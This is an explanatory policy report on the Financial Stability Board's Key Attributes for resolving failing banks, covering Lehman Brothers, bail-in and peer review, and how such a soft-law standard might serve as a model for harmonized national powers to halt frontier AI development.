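# The Financial Stability Board's Key Attributes as a model for internationally harmonized powers to halt AI development

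## Bank resolution, the Financial Stability Board and the idea of halting AI development

The Key Attributes are a 2011 international standard listing the legal powers every country should have to deal with a failing bank, or other financial firm, whose collapse could damage the wider economy. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which wrote them, coordinates financial policy among the larger economies and cannot make law. Most jurisdictions have nonetheless brought their laws into line with the standard, according to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026).

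The same approach might also suit artificial intelligence (AI). Some people want governments to have legal powers to stop development of the most advanced AI systems in an emergency, but such powers would be much less useful if only one or two countries had them. Financial regulators faced a similar problem in 2008, when many governments found they had no good way to close a large bank.

### Why ordinary insolvency is too slow for a large bank

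A bank's depositors can take their money out today, but the bank has lent much of it out in mortgages and business loans that take years to be repaid. Insolvency law works reasonably well for a company such as a furniture maker. A court freezes the creditors' claims while someone works out what the firm owns and owes, then the creditors argue and vote, and each gets a share. Freezing the claims on a bank, however, locks up money that other people need for wages and rent. Anyone who suspects a freeze is coming has good reason to withdraw first, and if enough people do, the bank will fail.

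Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, took almost no ordinary deposits at its parent company but depended on short-term borrowing much as other banks depend on deposits. The parent filed for bankruptcy at 1.30 a.m. on Monday 15 September 2008. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2011), which insures US deposits and winds up failed banks, Bank of America and then Barclays had backed away from buying the firm, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had refused to fund it without a buyer.

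Lehman's bankruptcy was slow to resolve. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, counted 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts (agreements whose value depends on the price of something else). Creditors filed claims of about $1.2 trillion. The insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions applied to the parts of the group outside the United States. American bankruptcy law stops most creditors from seizing assets but exempts derivatives, so Lehman's trading partners could cancel their contracts at once. Smaller partners did so within weeks, but the contracts of the large institutions took several years just to terminate.

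Lehman had also barely prepared for bankruptcy. It hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before filing, partly because its managers thought that planning for failure would bring it about. The court's examiner estimated that the abrupt filing destroyed up to $75 billion in value. Fleming and Sarkar repeat this figure but note that others dispute the derivatives losses, which make up a large part of it.

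The damage spread quickly to people who had never dealt with Lehman. Savers treat money market funds much like bank accounts. One such fund, the $62 billion Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, a little over one per cent of its assets. Its investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days. The FDIC reports that investors pulled about $310 billion out of US money market funds in the rest of that week, and that the Treasury eventually had to guarantee the funds.

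The FDIC thought a government with better powers could have handled Lehman's failure better. Its 2011 paper modeled the failure under a law Congress had passed in 2010. HousingWire quoted the paper's estimate that ordinary creditors could have recovered 97 cents on the dollar, compared with the 21 cents the bankruptcy plan then forecast. The estimate deserves some suspicion because the agency was judging how well it would have used a power it had just been given, the exercise assumed a prompt sale, and actual payments to Lehman's creditors later exceeded the early forecasts. The claim that creditors would have recovered more is easier to believe than the size of the gain.

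The United States already had a special procedure in 2008, but only for insured banks. Their holding companies generally went through the ordinary Bankruptcy Code, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac* explains. Britain had no standing procedure. Dave Ramsden, who worked at the British Treasury during the crisis and later became the Bank of England deputy governor responsible for bank resolution, recalled that the government could either let the banks go into insolvency and accept huge disruption or bail them out with public money. It bailed them out, at a cost he puts at £137 billion.

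### What happens over a resolution weekend

Resolution gives governments the third choice they had lacked. A public body, the resolution authority, takes charge of the failing firm, keeps its vital services running, and makes the owners and creditors bear the losses. It usually takes the decisive steps over a weekend, because markets are closed and a run cannot start until Monday.

If time allows, the authorities start preparing before the bank fails. For an ordinary failed bank in the United States, the FDIC normally begins its final planning 90 to 100 days ahead. Then, typically on a Friday, the authorities decide that the bank is no longer viable, or soon won't be, and has no reasonable prospect of recovery. The resolution authority takes control, and it can dismiss the managers and override the shareholders' votes. On Saturday and Sunday it works out what the assets are worth and picks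 a method. According to *Planning to fail* (Smith 2026), the Bank of England can sell the bank or move it into a temporary publicly owned "bridge" bank until it finds a buyer. It can also keep the bank open and rebuild its finances at the creditors' expense, which is called bail-in. For a small bank, it can use a modified insolvency that pays depositors first. Before markets open on Monday, the authority imposes the losses and announces what it has done, and the bank then opens. Repairing or breaking up the business can take years more.

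In practice, a resolution weekend is less orderly than that. On Friday 10 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank UK, the British arm of a failing Californian bank, withdrew £2.9 billion, or 30 per cent of its deposits. That evening the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the firm into the modified insolvency, in line with its existing plan for the firm. The announcement also signalled that the firm was for sale, and several possible buyers came forward. By Saturday evening a sale looked feasible, but the Bank kept preparing for both a sale and insolvency. HSBC's purchase became public at 7 a.m. on Monday. Ramsden reports that all deposits stayed safe and accessible, including those above the insured limit, and that the firm's shares and riskiest debt were written down in full.

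Bail-in is the least intuitive of these methods. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, mostly loans, funded by depositors (70), bondholders (20) and shareholders (10). Many borrowers default, and the bank's assets fall in value to 85, which is less than the 90 it owes depositors and bondholders.

In a bail-out, the government pays in 15 and takes all the shares, which are then worth 10. Depositors and bondholders lose nothing, but taxpayers lose 5, or more if the government lets the old shareholders keep a stake.

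In a liquidation, the liquidator has to sell the loans quickly. Suppose they fetch 65. If depositors rank ahead of bondholders, the bondholders get nothing and the depositors share the 65, losing 5 between them, though deposit insurance would cover some or all of that loss.

In a bail-in, the authority cancels the old shares, writes off 5 of the bonds and turns another 8 into new shares. The bank now has assets of 85, funded by 70 of deposits, 7 of bonds and 8 of shares. It is solvent again, and the former bondholders own it.

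| | Money at stake | Loss in a bail-out | Loss in a liquidation | Loss in a bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors | 70 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Bondholders | 20 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Shareholders | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Taxpayers | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The bail-out and the bail-in cost the same in total, but differ in who pays the last 5. Liquidation costs 20 more because of the hurried sale. This result depends heavily on the assumed price of 65. If a patient liquidator could get the full 85, the bondholders would recover 15, as in the bail-in, and the only gain from bail-in would be that the bank stayed open. The comparison with liquidation also matters in law, because under the rule Smith calls "No Creditor Worse Off", creditors who lose more in resolution than they would have lost in insolvency can claim compensation.

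Bail-in also needs enough bonds to absorb the loss, so British rules require the largest banks to issue a minimum amount in advance. The Bank of England's *Responding to crises*, published in April 2026 alongside a revised manual for bail-in, acknowledges that the UK has not yet needed to use the procedure.

### The Financial Stability Board and the G20's request

A country can give itself these powers, but a large bank operates in many countries at once. If the home authority writes down a bank's debts while a foreign court seizes the local branch, the result looks much like the collapse of Lehman. That was the argument for a common standard, and the push for one came from the leaders of the G20, a forum of the largest economies. The G20 set up the FSB in April 2009 to replace a looser grouping called the Financial Stability Forum. At their Pittsburgh summit that September, the leaders called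 for tools to resolve failing financial groups, and the FSB formed a steering group for this work in 2010.

The FSB has only about 40 staff, based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, but its members are powerful. The FSB (2026) lists 70 member institutions, drawn from 25 jurisdictions (including the European Union) and 10 international bodies, such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The national members oversee finance in their own jurisdictions. They include the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as well as China's finance ministry, central bank and main financial regulator. The FSB decides by consensus, without votes. Russia is also a member, but its authorities have agreed not to attend meetings for now.

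The FSB adopted the Key Attributes in October 2011. The guidance around them has grown since then, but the text of the twelve attributes is the same in the current edition, the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024). They range from the scope of the law and the powers of the authority to planning and cooperation across borders. The G20 leaders endorsed the standard at Cannes on 4 November 2011. The FSB cannot pass statutes, so the useful part of the G20's *Cannes Summit Final Declaration* (2011) was probably the leaders' commitment to "undertake the necessary legislative changes". On the same day the FSB (2011) described the standard as a point of reference for national reforms. That description understates the standard, which asks governments to let officials cancel shares over a weekend.

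### What a halt to AI development would stop

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents are stored as very large files of numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. During a training run, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and specialised chips repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Further training enables it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. For the most capable models, this takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months in data centres that can use as much electricity as a town. The developer may own the data centre or rent space in another company's.

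A trained model's weights are much easier to move than the machines that produced them. They fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further. Running one copy takes far less computing than the original training did.

Developers also use a new model themselves before anyone outside the company can. Their staff test it and use it to write software and do research that feeds into the next model. Frontier AI development includes both training models at least as capable as the best now available and using them inside the company. A model could therefore have large effects, or go badly wrong, without ever being on sale.

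A halt power is legal authority to order a developer, or the companies that supply its computing power, to stop specified development of this kind. The order might cover a single training run, or every run above a certain size and the internal use of a finished model. Most proposals relevant here concern a standby power, which a legislature enacts before any crisis and officials use only if a stated condition, the trigger, is met.

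Only a halt power lets a public authority stop AI development and keep it stopped. Other restraints on AI companies are easy to confuse with a halt. A ban on release keeps a model off the market, but the developer can go on training it and using it in-house. A recall withdraws a model that customers already have, but it can't retrieve downloaded weights and doesn't affect the next model. In a voluntary pause, the developer chooses to stop and may start again at any time, for instance because a competitor didn't stop.

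Supporters of legal powers to halt AI development, including some people who now want it to slow down, argue that a developer or regulator may discover a serious danger midway through a training run. They say a government that only then starts drafting a law will be as badly placed as finance ministries were in September 2008. Opponents answer that officials might use the powers by mistake or for political ends, that the powers would hold back valuable research, and that a country that stopped its own developers could hand the lead to developers elsewhere.

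The FSB is relevant to that last objection. A halt order in one country does not stop developers in other countries, and a company with data centres abroad might continue there. If the main AI states all had a comparable minimum of halt powers, each could act when the others did, though none would be obliged to. The banking precedent may help to show whether this would make much difference, and whether a standard with no legal force could lead states to adopt such powers.

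## The powers the Key Attributes ask every state to hold

The FSB fitted the twelve attributes into fifteen pages. Each is a short set of numbered paragraphs on what a country's law "should" provide.

| | Attribute | What it requires, in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scope | The law covers any financial firm whose failure could do wide damage, plus its holding company and the local branches of foreign firms |
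| 2 | Resolution authority | A named public body holds the powers |
| 3 | Resolution powers | That body can take over, sell, restructure or close a failing firm |
| 4 | Set-off, netting, collateralisation, segregation of client assets | Trading partners cannot cancel contracts just because resolution has begun |
| 5 | Safeguards | Losses fall in a set order, and courts compensate rather than reverse |
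| 6 | Funding of firms in resolution | Shareholders, creditors or the industry repay any temporary public funding |
| 7 | Legal framework conditions for cross-border cooperation | Authorities can support a foreign resolution |
| 8 | Crisis Management Groups | Home and main host authorities plan together for each of the largest firms |
| 9 | Institution-specific cross-border cooperation agreements | Those authorities agree in writing who will do what |
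| 10 | Resolvability assessments | Authorities check whether a firm's plan would work, and can make the firm change |
| 11 | Recovery and resolution planning | Important firms and their authorities prepare for failure in advance |
| 12 | Access to information and information sharing | Authorities can obtain and exchange what they need to know |

### A public body with the authority to act

Attribute 2 requires each country to name the public body that will use the powers. It must be an administrative body rather than a court, because decisions may be needed within hours. The Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes Assessment Methodology for the Banking Sector* (2016), a handbook for checking national laws against the standard, allows the resolution authority to be a central bank, a financial supervisor, a deposit insurer, a finance ministry or an agency created for the purpose. A country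 may also split the job between several bodies, as long as there is a way to identify which one leads.

The authority needs enough money and expertise to handle large and complicated firms. It also needs unimpeded access to them while it plans and when it acts. The law should protect the authority and its staff from liability for anything they do, or fail to do, in good faith. Without that protection, an official might well hesitate to cancel billions of pounds' worth of shares. Courts can still review the authority's decision.

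The attribute also calls for "operational independence", which is harder to define. Assessors look for safeguards against undue political or industry influence, such as rules on conflicts of interest and on removing the head of the authority. Yet a finance ministry can qualify, and the law can require government approval for decisions that put public money at risk. The FSB seems to want officials who can make technical judgements without interference, rather than a body wholly outside politics.

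Industry influence can be as much of a problem. The Financial Stability Board's *Peer Review of Japan* (2016) found that representatives of banking associations held five of the thirteen seats on the policy board of Japan's deposit insurer, which carries out resolutions. An earlier assessment under a joint programme of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank had recommended making the insurer more independent. Japan reformed its resolution law in 2013 but left the board as it was.

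### The twelve powers over a failing firm

Attribute 3.2 lists twelve powers, which the authority can use once it has judged that a firm is beyond recovery.

Five of the powers give the authority control of the firm. It can replace the directors and senior managers without proving that they caused the failure. It can also recover money, including bonuses already paid, from anyone it establishes was responsible for the failure. It can appoint an administrator to run the firm, or run the firm itself, ending contracts and selling assets as necessary. It can override shareholders' rights, such as the right to vote on a merger. It can also require other companies in the same group to keep supplying essential services, which matters because a bank's computer systems may belong to a sister company that is not a bank.

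Three more powers let the authority transfer the firm's business. It can move deposits, loans or shares to a healthy buyer or a bridge bank. It can also put bad or hard-to-value loans into a separate company that manages them and gradually runs them down. None of these transfers needs the consent of shareholders or creditors, though a buyer still has to agree. A transfer also doesn't count as a default under the firm's contracts.

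Bail-in is the power to impose losses on a failing bank's shareholders and creditors. The FSB allows the authority either to rebuild the bank's finances or to move its vital business into a new company, give that company capital and liquidate what remains of the old one. Under Attribute 3.5, the authority must be able to write down shares and unsecured, uninsured debts, in the order that a liquidation would follow, and to turn such debts into shares in the failed firm, its successor or its parent company. If the bank has issued bonds whose own terms provide for a write-down or conversion, the authority must be able to apply those terms too.

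The remaining three powers let the authority halt certain actions or close the firm. The authority can temporarily prevent trading partners from cancelling their contracts with the firm. It can suspend payments to unsecured creditors and customers, and stop creditors from seizing the firm's assets, although payments to clearing houses must continue. Finally, it can close all or part of the firm in an orderly way, while insured depositors are paid or moved to another bank. Customers should regain access to their everyday accounts promptly, for example within seven days.

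The authority can combine these powers in any order and treat parts of a firm differently. It might sell a bank's high-street branches while winding down its trading desk. Most of the powers exist to keep a business running under new control, so they are an imperfect model for a power meant mainly to halt AI development. The provisions that do stop something are more useful for the comparison.

### Closing to new business and pausing contracts

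Attribute 3.7 adds two powers over insurers. The authority can move policies to another insurer without every policyholder's consent, and it can put a failing insurer into run-off, which means the company stops selling new policies but continues to serve its existing ones.

Run-off suits a business with very long-term obligations, such as a life insurer that may owe people pensions for another forty years. Closing the insurer at once could leave older or sick customers unable to find other cover, but letting it sell more policies would add obligations it might not meet. In run-off, it sells no new policies and keeps existing ones in force, so its obligations shrink as policies expire.

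This power is probably the standard's closest equivalent to an order that stops an AI developer from training new models while customers keep using the old ones. But an insurer's obligations shrink over time, whereas a trained model remains as capable as it was, and the developer may still be using it for research.

When Lehman failed, its trading partners could cancel their derivatives at once. The pause on contracts in attribute 4 addresses this problem. The FSB prefers that resolution alone not entitle anyone to cancel, provided the firm keeps meeting its obligations. Where the law or the contract still allows cancellation, attribute 4.3 requires a power to suspend that right for a strictly limited time, for example no more than two business days. A two-day pause that began on a Friday night would give the authority until Tuesday to decide which contracts to transfer.

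During the pause, a trading partner can still cancel a contract for some other reason, such as a missed payment. The authority must also move all the contracts that a partner can offset against each other, or none of them. Suppose a failing bank owes a fund 10 on one contract, and the fund owes the bank 8 on another. Their agreement lets them offset the two, so the bank owes 2 overall. If the authority moved only the contract on which the fund pays, the fund would owe the bridge bank 8 and have to pursue an insolvent company for its 10.

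When the pause ends, a partner can cancel its contract because of the resolution only if the contract has stayed with the failed remnant instead of moving to a sound firm. The short time limit makes sense because the authority needs the pause only to make one decision, and markets can cope with two days of uncertainty much better than with two months. An order to halt AI development might have to last much longer, since officials could need months to understand a danger in a model.

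### What courts can do afterwards

Attribute 5 asks countries not to let courts block or reverse a measure that the authority took lawfully and in good faith. If someone has suffered an unjustified loss, the court should award compensation instead. Once the authority has sold a bank and moved its customers, a court would find it very hard to undo those steps. Buyers might also stay away if a judge could reverse the sale a month later.

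The Financial Stability Board (FSB) explains that courts keep their usual remedies when an authority exceeds its powers or acts in bad faith. The authority's power to act quickly is also subject to due process and to any legal remedies that the constitution protects. In some countries the authority needs a court order before it can act. The FSB accepts this if the authority allows for the time in its plans and the courts can move quickly, for instance by shortening deadlines or hearing an application without first notifying the bank.

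Losses must also follow the order of priority in a liquidation, starting with shareholders, and the "No Creditor Worse Off" rule protects creditors.

The arrangement is still hard on the owners of a bank that officials wrongly, but in good faith, judged to be failing, because they may get money but won't get the bank back. It depends on money being a fair substitute for what the owners lost. That is reasonable for shares and bonds, but less obviously so for a technology company that loses its lead while a government order keeps its computers idle.

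### Preparing a firm before it fails

Attribute 11 requires two kinds of plan for any firm whose failure could threaten financial stability. They are prepared in advance because a weekend is too short to work out how to divide up a bank that nobody has studied. The firm maintains a recovery plan, which sets out how it would rescue itself under severe stress, such as by raising capital or finding cash. The resolution plan is for use if recovery fails. It identifies the services that must continue, the ways to preserve them or wind them down, and the obstacles to doing so. It also covers how the authority will eventually hand the business back or finish closing it.

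Authorities should ensure that both plans are updated at least once a year. Firms must also ensure that important supply contracts would survive a resolution, since a plan to keep a bank open is of little use if its software supplier can cancel when the resolution begins.

Attribute 10 then requires the authorities to test whether the plan for each of the largest firms is realistic. They check whether payments could continue, how much the companies in a group owe one another, and whether the firm could produce accurate information quickly enough. If they find problems, they should be able to make the firm change its business practices, structure or organisation (attribute 10.5).

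The Financial Stability Board expects this power to cover orders to sell particular assets, limit or stop existing activities, and stay out of new lines of business. Authorities must be able to use it before a bank has any financial trouble, so they could in principle tell a profitable bank to give up an activity because it would make the bank too hard to close. They have to consider the effect on the bank's continuing business, and the law may give the bank a right of appeal.

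Attribute 10.5 may be a better precedent for AI than the more dramatic powers that authorities use over a resolution weekend, because it lets them restrict a healthy firm to prepare for a future emergency. The AI equivalent would be a power to make a developer organise its computing and staff so that a halt order could take effect quickly and officials could confirm that it had.

### A short text with the detail elsewhere

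The FSB described what an authority must be able to achieve and left the legal form to each country, because its members' legal systems differ too much for a single model banking act. A government can write a separate law for failing banks or adapt its ordinary insolvency law. It can also divide a power between institutions. The FSB notes that in Australia, for example, the government has ways to create something like a bridge bank, while the banking regulator can move a failing bank's business into one.

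States have some freedom over the form of their powers, but the Financial Stability Board counts a power as a resolution power only if an administrative authority can use it, it can override the rights of third parties, and it works without the consent of the bank, its shareholders or its creditors. A supervisor's power to give a bank strong advice would therefore not qualify, even if banks often followed the advice.

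The FSB also left the core text unchanged while adding material around it. According to the FSB, its members agreed in 2011 to develop further guidance on applying the standard in different legal systems and industries. In 2014 they added annexes on insurers, clearing and payment systems, client assets and information sharing. In 2024 they expanded the annex on clearing and payment systems to cover the money needed to resolve a failing clearing house.

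The annexes are formally guidance and not part of the standard, but they can carry more weight in practice because the FSB copies the parts it considers important for compliance into its handbooks for assessors. This lets the FSB make its expectations more specific without revising the standard, which the G20 leaders have endorsed.

The Key Attributes require recovery and resolution plans from insurers that "could be systemically significant or critical" if they failed, but leave open which insurers those are. The Financial Stability Board used to publish a list of the most important ones, but discontinued the process in 2022. Its *Scope of Insurers Subject to the Recovery and Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) gives national authorities six things to consider: the insurer's nature, its scale, its complexity, its cross-border activities, its links with other firms, and how easily others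 could replace it. The guidance sets no numerical thresholds, but an insurer must have a plan if it provides a service whose sudden loss would materially harm the economy or financial system and which others could not replace in reasonable time and at reasonable cost.

A fixed text can become outdated. Attribute 8 still requires the crisis management groups to report to an FSB Peer Review Council, which, according to a footnote, the FSB has not set up. This is a minor drawback compared with renegotiating the text each time an industry changes. The arrangement looks attractive for AI, since any figure for the size of a training run might be out of date within a year or two. Governments could agree on a short list of powers and put the technical definitions in annexes that they revise more often.

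### How an assessor checks a power

Broad wording makes it easier for governments to agree, but also to claim that they already comply. The FSB's 2016 handbook addresses this by setting "essential criteria" for each attribute, including sixteen for Attribute 3 alone. Assessors base grades only on these criteria, and explanatory notes help them interpret the criteria. Governments can use the handbook to examine their own laws, and FSB peer reviewers, the IMF and the World Bank can use it to assess those laws.

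Bail-in shows how this works. The Financial Stability Board breaks the power in attribute 3.5 into seven actions that an assessor can look for in a country's law. The authority should be able to:

- cancel or write down the existing shares
- cancel or write down unsecured, uninsured debts
- turn such debts into shares
- override existing shareholders' right to be offered new shares first
- issue new shares
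- issue warrants, which are rights to obtain shares later, so that it can correct the division of ownership after a fuller valuation
- suspend trading in the bank's shares and bonds

The law may give the authority an explicit bail-in power, or a general power to value claims and distribute losses, so long as the authority can use it both to write debts down and to convert them. The law does not have to use the word "bail-in". If the law is unclear, the country has to show that the power exists.

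Assessors then choose one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. They should not just count the criteria a country meets, because some matter more than others in a given banking system. A country with good rules but weak practice can still be materially non-compliant. The FSB admits that the gap between the two middle grades is wide and that choosing between them may be difficult. It left the gap deliberately, to make assessors take a clear position.

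Even with these criteria, countries' powers differ in reach. The FSB reports that bail-in powers in China and Singapore cover certain subordinated debt but generally exclude senior debt, which ranks above it for repayment. Singapore's authorities argue that excluding senior debt leaves banks with enough capacity to absorb losses and reduces the risk of panic spreading to other firms.

### Japan's alternative to bail-in

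It is harder to say whether Japan holds one of the minimum powers, because its law gives the authorities no general power to write down a failed bank's debts and turn them into shares. The Japanese authorities report that they can get the same economic result in another way.

Under the plan the Financial Stability Board describes for Japan's three largest banks, losses in a group first pass up to its holding company. If the holding company is insolvent or likely to become so, the prime minister can approve its resolution after consulting a council of senior ministers and officials. Some of its bonds then convert or lose their value under their own terms. Over a weekend, with a court's permission, the authorities move the important assets and debts to a bridge company that the deposit insurer owns. The shareholders and remaining creditors stay with the old company, which goes into ordinary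 insolvency. The insurer expects to pass the bridge company's business to a private buyer within two years.

The simplified bank from the earlier example shows how close this comes to the result of a bail-in. After its losses, the bank had assets of 85, deposits of 70 and bonds of 20. In this version, which leaves out the holding company, the authorities move all the deposits and 70 of assets to the bridge, and the deposit insurer adds 8 of new capital. The old company keeps the other 15 of assets, so its bondholders recover up to 15 of the 20 they are owed. In the bail-in they ended up with 7 of bonds and 8 of shares, also worth 15. They lose 5 either way, provided the assets sell for their full value in insolvency.

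In a bail-in, the bondholders provide the new capital and own the bank afterwards, whereas in the Japanese version the deposit insurer provides the 8, owns the bridge, and bears the loss if the bridge then loses money. Japanese law provides for the industry to repay such costs, but allows the government to cover part of them in extreme circumstances.

For this reason the FSB considers it "not clear" that Japan meets attribute 3.5. The standard allows bail-in through a bridge company, but it is uncertain whether creditors' claims in Japan would become shares in that new company or in the failed one. The wording of the attribute favors the FSB's position, because Japan can make creditors take the losses but has not shown that it can make them supply the new company's capital.

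The 2016 review found other gaps between Japan's law and the attributes. The pause on cancelling contracts had no fixed limit and could last as long as necessary to avoid severe disruption, though the authorities said they would take the two-day example into account. The court could check only whether a transfer met the legal conditions, not whether it was wise, but the reviewers still worried that getting its permission might take too long on a resolution weekend.

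The reviewers were also concerned that Japan's authorities could still put public money into a large bank before it became insolvent and protect all its creditors. Credit rating agencies expected them to do so and rated the banks' debt accordingly. The authorities replied that limiting their choices might make a crisis slower or more expensive to deal with. They added that Japan had generally recovered the public money it spent on banks in the late 1990s, although it took time. The reviewers asked for clearer guidance on when each procedure would apply, because banks and their creditors may take more risks if they expect a rescue. A list of minimum powers could not settle this disagreement, because it leaves governments free to keep other powers and to prefer them.

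The Financial Stability Board expressed its doubt about conversion in August 2016 and again, in almost the same words, in January 2026. A standard for AI halt powers could face a similar dispute. A government might report that it needed no new law because it could already stop a training run by cutting off a data centre's electricity, but the developer could still copy the weights and continue elsewhere. Assessors could judge the government's claim only if the standard specified whether a halt must also cover the weights and any work the developer moves to another site.

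## How a non-binding standard gets states to change their laws

The FSB states at the front of the Key Attributes and its other recent reports that its decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. In Article 23 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), its members likewise disclaim any intention of creating legal rights or duties through the charter itself. A country that ignores the Key Attributes therefore breaks no law, and no court can order it to comply. It may still break a promise to other governments, which can have consequences.

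After the G20's Los Cabos summit in 2012, the FSB's members decided to set it up as an association under Swiss law to give it legal personality (FSB, 2018). This status lets it sign contracts and employ people, but it can't require a national parliament, such as Brazil's, to pass a law.

States that ratify a treaty accept a duty under international law, and a state that breaks it has acted unlawfully even if no court can punish it. A non-binding standard, which lawyers often call soft law, sets out what states have agreed to do without making it a legal duty. The European Union (EU) can go further than most treaties because its members have given common institutions the power to make law for them. When the EU adopts a directive, every member state must write the required result into its own law by a deadline. If a state fails to do so, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court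 of Justice, which can eventually fine it.

Outside Europe, financial regulators rarely use binding agreements. In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, the political scientist Beth Simmons (2001) attributes this partly to how quickly markets change. Formal negotiations would fall behind, so small groups of regulators work on narrow questions and produce non-binding agreements.

### What FSB members promise one another

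At Cannes the G20 leaders promised the legislative changes that the standard required, and in its preamble the FSB asks countries to use such changes to bring their laws closer together. The promise probably helped because countries send central bank governors, heads of regulators and deputy finance ministers to the FSB's decision-making body, the Plenary. These officials would often advise on a bank resolution bill at home, so after agreeing the standard they could propose it there and point to their own head of government's commitment. The FSB also reports on progress to the G20's finance ministers and leaders.

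None of this binds a legislature. The endorsement's own effect is also hard to isolate, because many of the same governments had just been through a banking crisis and had their own reasons to act.

Under Article 6 of the Charter, FSB members also commit to implementing international financial standards, undergoing regular peer reviews and taking part in monitoring. In its framework for these reviews, the FSB (2010) hoped that encouragement from peers would produce a "race to the top". A small team of experts from member states and international bodies drafts a report, a committee discusses it, and the Plenary approves it. The FSB then publishes the report with any comments from the country concerned, and checks whether the country does what it agreed to do. If the country lags behind, other members may press it to follow through.

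The FSB reviewed resolution laws early, in its *Thematic Review on Resolution Regimes* (2013). Martin Gruenberg of the FDIC chaired the team of fifteen, which included officials from China, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. Officials presumably dislike explaining gaps in their law to foreign colleagues they meet several times a year, and a published report gives supporters of reform at home something to quote. Countries face little penalty beyond this, and because the Plenary decides by consensus, a country under review has a say in approving the report about itself.

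The IMF and the World Bank provide a more independent check by assessing countries' financial systems against international standards. FSB members have promised to undergo an assessment every five years and to publish the detailed version, which contains the grades. This was a change for many of them. When the FSB published its framework in January 2010, nine of the 24 member jurisdictions, including Germany and Japan, had completed an assessment without ever publishing the grades. The United States, China and Indonesia were still going through their first one.

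The IMF has more leverage over a country that needs a loan. Simmons reports that bank capital standards came up in every discussion of economic plans with the Asian countries that sought the IMF's help in the late 1990s. A rich country that doesn't borrow from the IMF is free to ignore its advice.

### The EU turns the standard into law

The strongest legal pressure came from the EU. The FSB's reviewers wrote in 2013 that a proposed directive on failing banks would be a major step in aligning member states' laws with the Key Attributes. The EU adopted it in 2014 as the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive. It required member states to give a resolution authority the main powers in the Key Attributes, including bail-in, and to make banks plan for failure. Member states had to apply most of the directive from January 2015 and the bail-in rules by January 2016.

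Only six EU countries had their own seats at the FSB in 2014: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The directive applied to all 28 countries then in the EU, so it extended much of the FSB's standard to 22 countries that had made no promise to the FSB. The EU treaties required those countries to comply with the directive.

This route depends on a body that can legislate for several countries at once, which the FSB's members outside Europe do not have. It can also be slow. The Key Attributes have covered insurers since 2011, but the EU's directive on failing insurers entered into force only in January 2025. The FSB reports that member states have until January 2027 to put it into national law.

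### How foreign regulators and investors respond

A large bank usually wants to operate abroad, and the host authorities decide whether to let it in and on what terms. If its home country could deal with its failure only through ordinary insolvency, a cautious host might refuse to let the bank open a branch and insist on a separate local company with its own capital. That would be expensive for the bank, which could no longer move that capital to wherever it was most useful. The bank would then have a reason to ask its own government for a better resolution law.

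Some of this pressure is more formal. The EU decides whether other countries' banking rules are equivalent to its own. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog cites these decisions as an example of how unequal the setting for financial soft law can be.

Reputation seems to matter a good deal in poorer countries. According to *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), banks and regulators in low- and lower-middle-income countries have strong incentives to adopt international standards because they want to improve their standing with foreign investors and regulators. Politicians there also hope to attract foreign capital.

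### Simmons on copying and diverging

Simmons explains why market pressure is enough to spread some financial rules but not others. In her account, a leading regulator, mainly the United States, has such a large market that it can set rules to suit itself and keep them even if other countries' rules differ. Whether and how those rules spread depends on whether other countries gain by copying them or by diverging, and on whether divergence harms the leading state.

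| | Divergence harms the leading state | Divergence does it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Bank capital rules: markets spread them, and international bodies offer information and technical help | Accounting rules for companies that sell shares to the public: markets spread them, and international bodies matter little |
| **Others gain little by copying, or lose** | Money-laundering rules: the leading state applies political pressure, often through an international body | Information-sharing between securities regulators: pairs of countries make their own agreements |

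Bank capital rules require banks to fund themselves partly with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. The United States and Britain agreed a common approach in the 1980s, and the G-10, a group of leading economies that includes both, soon adopted a version of it. Other countries had no duty to follow, but their banks risked looking weaker than competitors if they didn't. By 1994 all 129 countries in a survey cited by Simmons had some capital requirement, and 92 per cent reportedly used an approach like the international one, though she allows that these figures may be exaggerated.

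With money laundering, by contrast, countries had a reason to hold out, because bank secrecy attracts business and each country that gives it up makes it more profitable for the rest. The United States first tried to act alone, with a 1988 law that let the president cut foreign banks off from the American payment clearing system if they would not keep records of large cash deposits. The law achieved little. The United States then won European support for an international body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which could put pressure on many countries at once. For several years, Turkey was the only FATF member that had not made money laundering a crime. It changed its law after the FATF sanctioned it.

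Simmons concedes that her account fits the information-sharing case least well, and that it is hard to measure in advance how much harm another country's rules will do. Her article also focuses on how rules spread and has little on whether countries apply them well.

She wrote too early to cover resolution laws, and they are hard to place in her scheme. A badly handled bank failure abroad can plainly harm the United States or Britain, but it is less clear that other countries gain by copying American and British laws. A credible resolution regime may make a country's banks more welcome abroad, but giving up rescues may also raise those banks' borrowing costs, because creditors lend more cheaply to a bank they expect the government to rescue. Investors can compare capital ratios every quarter, whereas they may not learn how good a resolution law is until a bank fails. Market pressure was therefore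 probably weaker than it had been for capital rules, so peer reviews and the EU would have had to do more to get states to change their laws. AI companies might give governments a similar reason to depart from a shared standard.

### Public lists of countries with weak controls

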